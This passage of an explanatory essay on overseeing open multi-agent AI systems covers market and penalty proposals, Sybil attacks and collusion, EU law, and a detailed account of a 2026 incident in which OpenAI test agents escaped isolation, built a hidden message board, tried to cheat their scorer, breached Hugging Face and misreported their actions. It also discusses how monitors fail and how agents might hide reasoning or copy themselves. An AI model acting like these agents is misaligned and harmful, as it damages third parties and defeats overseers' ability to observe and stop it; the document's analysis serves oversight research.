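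The table gives the share of interactions that broke the norm in one resource-sharing set-up without hostile agents.

| Method | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.520 | 0.754 | 0.706 |
| Intervention by extra penalties only | 0.520 | 0.754 | 0.708 |
| Intervention by changing policies only | 0.411 | 0.627 | 0.630 |
| Full intervention system | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.634 |
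| Hard limit on requests | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The extra penalties had almost no effect, and changing the agents' policies produced the entire improvement. The article nevertheless concludes that penalties proportional to responsibility are sufficient, and it proves a theorem that large enough penalties keep violations below a ceiling. The theorem may hold under its assumptions, but these results don't support the conclusion. They are also discouraging for open systems, because a designer usually can't change the policy of an agent that somebody else owns.

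The hard limit eliminated violations and gave the highest total reward. With 50 agents, the reward was 2.600, compared with 2.475 for the intervention system and 2.449 for ordinary learning. The limit works so well because a program controls the agents' access to the resource, and "too large a share" is easy to define.

Intervention became less effective in larger groups. With 500 agents, it reduced violations by 1.5 per cent when no agents were hostile and by 4.1 per cent when 5 per cent were hostile. After agents turned hostile, the median delay before an alarm was 71 steps. When 10 per cent of the agents were hostile and the system produced a responsibility score, its top suspect was a hostile agent 97 per cent of the time on average. With 50 or 100 agents, intervention also made the shares of the resource slightly less equal.

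### Proposals for economies of AI agents

Two papers from Google DeepMind propose using markets to steer AI agents. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to trade with one another too fast for people to supervise each deal. They classify the resulting economies by whether somebody designed them and by how "permeable" they are, meaning how easily events inside them affect the human economy and vice versa. They think current trends lead to an unplanned and highly permeable economy, in which a crash among trading agents could harm people who took no part in the trading.

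A separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, could limit such damage. But no single designer can set how easily effects pass between the agent economy and the ordinary one, because that depends on the choices of everyone who connects them.

The paper also suggests giving every user the same budget of this currency. Agents would bid on their users' behalf for scarce things such as computing time and access to data. If two agents want the same holiday flat, one could give way in return for a payment and spend the money on something its user wants more. The aim, taken from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that no user should prefer another's purchases and leftover money to their own. But equal budgets wouldn't make the agents equally skilful. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users.

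*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) is about the possibility that a network of agents could become generally intelligent although none of its members is. It applies Pigou's idea to a database that many agents share. An agent that fills the database with repetitive text makes searching slower and less accurate for the rest, so it would pay a fee that rises with the similarity between its text and what is already there. Setting this fee requires much more knowledge than setting Pigou's toll, because a second report of the same fact may be useless or may be valuable confirmation. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the fee would need a separate way of estimating the value of information for each kind of problem.

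The same paper proposes circuit breakers that slow or stop trading when activity rises abnormally. It recommends keeping the thresholds secret, because agents could learn to stay just below a known one. A toll, by contrast, has to be public, because drivers can't respond to a price they don't know.

Neither paper tests its proposals, and the second says that many of the measures still need development. It relies on several layers of protection in the hope that they won't all fail for the same reason. For example, agents would have to meet safety standards before entering the market, and human overseers could intervene afterwards.

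*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) starts from the institutions a society of agents would need. It follows the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan divides each of these four functions into four kinds of institution, and each of those sixteen into four again, which gives a checklist of 64 items that includes courts, law-making and the teaching of values.

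Ruan applies the checklist to OpenClaw, software that people use to run their own AI agents, and to the services around it. These include Moltbook, a social network with more than 770,000 registered agents, of which about 12 per cent were active during one study. At most 19 per cent of the checklist items had any counterpart in public documents, though other ways of counting gave between 17 and 30 per cent. Most of what existed was technical infrastructure, and there was almost no active governance.

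The checklist can show what is missing, but not whether adding it would improve the agents' behaviour. Parsons assumed that societies tend towards integration, whereas some agents will try to get round any institution. Ruan acknowledges this and describes the scheme as a design specification, not a prediction of what agents will do. The clearest evidence from actual use concerns admission. Anyone could publish add-on "skills" for OpenClaw agents in an open registry, and Ruan reports an attack involving 1,184 malicious ones.

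### New identities, exit and collusion

If an expelled agent can return under a new name, its owner loses only what the new name costs. Friedman and Resnick (2001) showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that communities can protect themselves by making newcomers earn trust or pay to enter. Both measures also put honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

An owner can also use many names at once, which is called a Sybil attack. If a market gives every registered name an equal budget, and 99 people register once while another registers 100 times, that person controls just over half of the money. Douceur (2002) argued in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

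*Virtual Agent Economies* therefore suggests requiring proof that certain accounts each belong to a different person, based on an iris scan or on connections to people the system has already verified. That would stop one person from registering a hundred times, but not from paying 99 others to register and hand over their accounts. Fees are less vulnerable than equal budgets to people who hold several accounts. A courier who crosses the bridge under ten names still pays for ten crossings, provided the price doesn't depend on the name.

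If agents must pay a deposit, one that misbehaves and leaves can still lose money. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that agents pay a deposit before taking on a high-stakes task and forfeit it if an independent AI overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently. Ethereum already requires deposits from the computers that confirm its transactions. If one of them signs two conflicting versions of the record, the signatures prove the offence, and the network takes part of that computer's deposit. Negligence is much harder to prove, so the AI overseer would sometimes punish honest agents and could become a target for manipulation.

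Honest agents may also leave strict markets. Safety checks take time and computing power, so agents that skip them can charge less. If customers can't tell the difference, strict markets lose business to lax ones. The paper proposes safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, and international agreements so that no country becomes a haven for agents that skip the checks. Both measures depend on people outside the market, since customers must value the certificates and governments must keep the agreements.

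Buyers in an electronic fish market could collude by agreeing beforehand to wait for a low price, and every message they then sent inside the market would still follow the rules. Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching transaction records for suspicious patterns, such as money that moves in circles. But they also cite simulations in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high by observing the market, without communicating with each other.

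*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence of this outside simulations, from German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins didn't rise if only one adopted it, but rose substantially if both did. The data don't show how the programs reached those prices, and a regulator would have the same difficulty finding out, since there may be no agreement to find.

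### Who enforces the rules

Every method except purely social control needs somebody to control access, collect fees or hold deposits. *Distributional AGI Safety* accepts that its market would need some central enforcement, and warns that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take control of it and switch off the safeguards or use them against others. The paper suggests having several independent overseers, and licensed private firms that compete to certify agents. If firms compete, however, an agent's owner may choose the least strict one.

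An enforcer's interests sometimes coincide with everyone else's. If the toll on Pigou's second road is worth *t* hours, a share 1 − *t* of the drivers use it, so the revenue is *t*(1 − *t*). This is highest when *t* is half an hour, so an owner who wants only money sets the toll that produces the best split. This result depends on drivers being able to take the other road without paying a toll. Being able to leave makes agents harder to punish, but it also limits what an enforcer can demand of them. If the owner buys the first road too, she can raise both tolls until people start staying at home.

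## What designers can still oversee

The last step of the argument is that designers of large open systems give up some oversight along with some control. Oversight means being able to foresee, observe, attribute and stop what agents do, and a person may be able to do some of these things but not others. For example, a camera on the bridge may show that a robot is blocking the way, but not who owns it or how to switch it off.

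### Who holds each power

If an agent runs on a language model, at least three parties may share in overseeing it: the developer who trained the model, the deployer who gave the agent its job, and the operator who runs the platform where agents meet. The table shows what each can typically do in an open system, and what usually nobody can.

| Power | Developer | Deployer | Platform operator | Usually nobody |
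|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresee | Test the model | Test its own agents, singly or together | Require members to test their agents together | Test every mix of agents that may turn up |
| Observe | Read sessions on its own servers | Read its own agents' records | Watch activity on the platform | Follow events across all owners and platforms |
| Attribute | Link a session to a customer | Link an action to one of its agents | Link an action to a registered account | Trace every unregistered agent to a person |
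| Stop | Block a customer | Switch off its own agents | Exclude an agent | Shut down agents on every platform |

A developer can read an agent's sessions or block its user only while the developer runs the model itself. It can do neither when other people download the model and run their own copies. An operator can exclude an agent from its own system, but the agent can continue elsewhere.

### Why testing each agent is not enough

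Jennings warned that the behaviour of the whole is hard to predict from its parts, and the same problem affects safety tests. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, points out that agents which each pass their own tests can still fail as a group.

Suppose one of a courier firm's agents can read customers' addresses but can't send messages outside the firm, and another can send messages outside but can't read the addresses. Each passes a privacy test on its own, but if the first includes an address in a request to the second, the second can leak it. Reid and colleagues describe a similar failure in which an agent without permission for an action asks an agent that has permission. The second agent often complies, because developers don't generally train language models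 to question the authority of whoever instructs them.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system in a controlled environment. Testers start with a few agents and a narrow range of actions, then increase both. They also introduce faults such as missing agents and contradictory data.

These tests have to be repeated many times, because the same starting point can lead to different results. If a group fails in one run out of 100 on average, there is a 74 per cent chance that 30 runs will all go well. It takes about 300 runs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. That requires a lot of computation if each run involves a thousand agents working for a week.

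In an open system, the tester also doesn't have the other parties' agents. She can build plausible substitutes, but the real agents may behave differently or change after the test. They may also conceal what they can do, and if an agent has a reason to hide its abilities, testing can prove that it has a particular ability but never that it lacks one.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test used ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

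OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got round both restrictions. They turned an internal service for distributing software into a message board and used it to share what they found. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

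Many of these agents had tasks they couldn't complete in the intended way, so they looked for ways to cheat the program that scored them. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others gave up their own chance of success to get information for the group. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the required answers, but they expected the program to reject answers obtained by cheating. But OpenAI's version didn't check how the agents had obtained their answers.

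A longer technical report by OpenAI gives the dates when people noticed and responded to the agents' activity. The table combines these dates with the other two accounts.

| 2026 | What agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | During training, agents left messages for one another and gained unauthorised internet access | In late May, a team at OpenAI observed both |
| 26–27 June | Agents took administrator control of the software service | An alert led staff to an ExploitGym test and its message board, but they advised that the test need not stop |
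| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents made the service fail | OpenAI took it offline, closed some of the routes the agents had used, and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new board and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Agents were by then targeting OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
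| 19–21 July | Agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters | An alert on 19 July started an investigation. OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face the next day and made it public on 21 July |

The victim stopped the attack six days before OpenAI, the agents' owner, noticed the activity that led to the discovery. OpenAI then stopped the ExploitGym tests and disconnected the research systems from the internet. By 23 July, it had reported shutting down all work that used the main model's family, but it found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. It also paused some training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its account on 26 August.

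### What a single owner missed

OpenAI owned every agent, the computers they ran on and the network between them, and no outside party had brought in an agent of its own. OpenAI therefore had far more power over these agents than any one participant in an open system would have. The incident shows that oversight can fail badly even in a closed system. Because the system was closed, the incident isn't evidence that openness destroys oversight. A company can also create a multi-agent system by accident. In this case, thousands of separate tests became one system once the agents had a shared place to write.

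OpenAI trains some models to cooperate through an official messaging tool. It now thinks this training led agents to look for other channels when they didn't have the tool.

People at OpenAI had seen the message boards in May and June, so observation worked better than the outcome suggests. But the people in charge of the response on 5 July didn't know about the board or didn't recognise its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. More monitoring would have helped little unless the people who could stop the tests also learned the results.

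Tests of single agents might well have missed the danger. OpenAI describes one agent that was considering running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. It wrote in its reasoning that it should not, and paused. Then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. A tester who examined it alone just before that message would have seen an agent that respected its limits. Some other agents that found the board refused to take part.

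The setting was unusual in several ways:

- OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The monitors that it used elsewhere to check agents' written reasoning were not running on these tests either.
- No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.
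- Some agents had far more computation for reasoning than OpenAI's customers can buy, and agents that used more were more likely to join the board.
- A research model that OpenAI never intended to release accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, accounted for the other 5 per cent.

OpenAI later repeated the tests with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT, and reports that the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. This is the company's own preliminary figure, but it is a good reason not to assume that ordinary agents would behave the same way. The 1,200 agents were also a small share of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched.

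The outside investigation had limits too. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, agreed on the questions and could remove confidential information. The investigators didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or trace the behaviour to training. The Decoder reports that METR has called for broader investigations of such incidents that would examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR expects such investigations to take weeks or months.

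### How much people can review

At one minute each, 70,000 messages and files would take a reviewer about 1,170 hours to read, or 29 weeks of full-time work. The agents posted an average of more than nine items a minute for about five days, so keeping up would have taken nine or ten people reading around the clock.

Reviewers can save time by checking a random sample. A 5 per cent sample contains 3,500 items and takes about 58 hours. If ten of the 70,000 items are bad, the chance of finding at least one is

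1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Raising this chance to 95 per cent requires a 26 per cent sample, which takes about 300 hours. Sampling works much better when misconduct is common. With 100 bad items, a 5 per cent sample has a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the afternoon of 11 July, about 60 per cent of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. A reviewer who read ten messages at random would almost certainly have seen at least one about the attack, but would still have had to recognise it. The number of messages therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI failed to notice the attack.

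Working out exactly what each agent did is much harder. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Even if the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, one person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to finish them.

### Automated monitors

The usual reply is that software can do the reading, which fits the law of requisite variety. OpenAI now requires monitors to check agents' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At the average rate in July, agents would post more than 500 further items in that hour.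 OpenAI is also working on systems that would stop a test automatically if nobody responded.

OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. They may do worse when agents misbehave in an unfamiliar way.

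False alarms limit how much time monitors save. Suppose 70,000 items include ten bad ones, and a monitor catches nine of them but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless items. It raises about 709 alarms, of which only nine are real, and checking each for 30 minutes takes about 350 hours. A second monitor can catch bad items that the first misses, but only if it makes different mistakes. If each monitor misses 10 per cent of bad items, both miss 1 per cent when their mistakes are independent and 10 per cent when they miss the same items.

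Shared mistakes were a concern in the outside investigation because Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on analysis agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These agents used about $400,000 worth of computation and produced more than a thousand pages. The investigators say they couldn't have done the work in the available time without them. But the agents overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. One, for example, described a deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators didn't catch any analysis agent lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

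The messages were also hard to read. Many were long strings of capital letters, code names and abbreviations that a reviewer needed a lot of context to understand. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, misreported what an agent had done or what had resulted. The cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect.

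The investigation found that when agents reasoned about altering their records, their target was the automated scorer. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"?* reports instead that agents worked to hide their tracks from human researchers. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, writes that the agents only rarely appeared to want to deceive people. One of the worst cases was a malicious software change with a misleading description.

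Reid and colleagues warn that agents' messages could become less readable. Models reason in ordinary language largely because they learned from human writing, and training for speed or efficiency could push them towards codes that people can't follow. Even readable reasoning may not match the strategy an agent actually uses. If developers train agents to avoid setting off monitors, the agents may learn to hide misconduct instead of avoiding it. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the monitors' scores out of training. They also suggest having software rephrase messages between agents, which blocks many hidden signals but not all.

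### When agents belong to several organisations

Reid and colleagues divide multi-agent systems into three tiers according to the rules that all the agents' owners share.

Under **singular governance**, one organisation owns every agent. It can record everything, test the agents together and switch them all off. The framework recommends limiting how many decisions each human reviewer handles and occasionally inserting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Stopping an agent should also stop any agents it started, which could otherwise keep running unnoticed. As a backup, each agent can have a time limit.

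Under **federated governance**, several organisations accept common rules but keep control of their own agents. Nobody can see the whole system unless the members agree to share information. Under the proposed framework, each member would sign its agents' records so that it can't later deny having supplied them. Members would also share a system for identifying agents, test their agents together and monitor the whole group for harmful patterns.

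In such a system, it can become too late to stop an agent. In one of the framework's examples, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to pay more than $10,000. Switching off the agent doesn't cancel the deal, because the agreement also involves the seller, so the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process. To prevent this, the agent could check its authority again before committing, and the marketplace could allow cancellations for a short period.

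In **open environments**, agents meet without a common authority. A deployer can restrict its agent so tightly that even a hostile stranger can't get it to do much harm. The deployer can instead give the agent more freedom and rely on voluntary standards, but it can't make anyone else adopt them. Even if most agents behave well, that may not be enough. Reid and colleagues cite research in which one persuasive hostile agent lowered a debating group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

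Agents in an open system are hardest to stop if they can copy themselves to other computers. The deployer could switch off the original while its copies kept running, and no authority could shut them all down. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting agents' money and computing resources and using less capable models, but they accept that a deployer can only partly control this risk.

The framework collects possible measures without testing how well they work, and much of its account of open environments concerns what could happen. But in consultations up to mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely connected agents across different parts of the business, and that agents dealing with the public usually had narrow jobs and strict limits. Designers can keep oversight by limiting agents even when more autonomy is possible, although tighter limits also make the agents less useful.

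### Tracing an agent to its owner

Hugging Face had detailed records of the attack but didn't know who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, the two companies compared evidence. Login details that OpenAI had recovered from its agents matched ones that Hugging Face knew had been stolen, and the address of an OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's records. Neither company could have made this connection from its own records.

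Chan (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, proposes shared systems outside the agents that would make such tracing easier. They would have three functions:

- linking actions and other information to particular agents, their users or other responsible parties
- shaping how agents interact, for example by helping them communicate and form agreements
- detecting harmful actions and remedying them.

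Chan compares these systems to HTTPS, which lets a web browser check that it has reached the right site and encrypts the traffic between them. For couriers, the equivalents would be a number plate anyone could check, standard forms for agreeing to deliver a parcel, and an office that handles damage reports and can order refunds.

Parts of this infrastructure are already in use. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026, which lets shops and banks tell when an agent is paying rather than the cardholder in person. Visa and Stripe have launched similar systems. Agents can also identify themselves to websites with Web Bot Auth, but sites don't have to require it. Technical standards exist for digital credentials that would work across many platforms, but Reid and colleagues report that there is no widely trusted body to issue them to agents. On Moltbook, the social network for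 agents, researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million registered agents.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent to its owner without requiring every agent to register in advance. An investigator places a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where the suspicious agent will read it. The company that supplies the agent's model then searches its records for the canary, which can identify the customer. In tests, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them, and a version that relies on meaning instead of exact words survived paraphrasing. The method needs a supplier that keeps records and is willing to search them, so it can't trace an agent whose owner runs a downloaded model at home.

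Finding the owner doesn't settle who caused what. In July, one agent found working login details, others discovered flaws, and hundreds more reused and extended their work. Separating their contributions matters less when one company owns all the agents. If the 700 agents had belonged to 700 owners, investigators could have identified every owner and still had no obvious way to divide the blame. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the incident raised questions about liability even with a single owner. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible.

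Reports of the smaller failures that companies discover internally would help other organisations prepare, but Reid and colleagues say these failures remain largely unreported. Existing databases mostly contain incidents that have already become public.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. To the extent appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

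- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware that people tend to trust automated results too readily
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

These requirements cover foreseeing, observing and stopping. Article 12 helps with attribution by requiring high-risk systems to record events automatically. But both articles apply to individual AI systems, so they fit a courier firm that runs all its own agents much better than a bridge where many firms' agents meet, because one firm's stop button doesn't work on another firm's agents.

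The duties also depend on a system's purpose. A program that assigns parcels to human couriers based on their past behaviour would normally count as high-risk, because the Act lists this use of AI in employment, but a program that only chooses routes for delivery robots might not.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.
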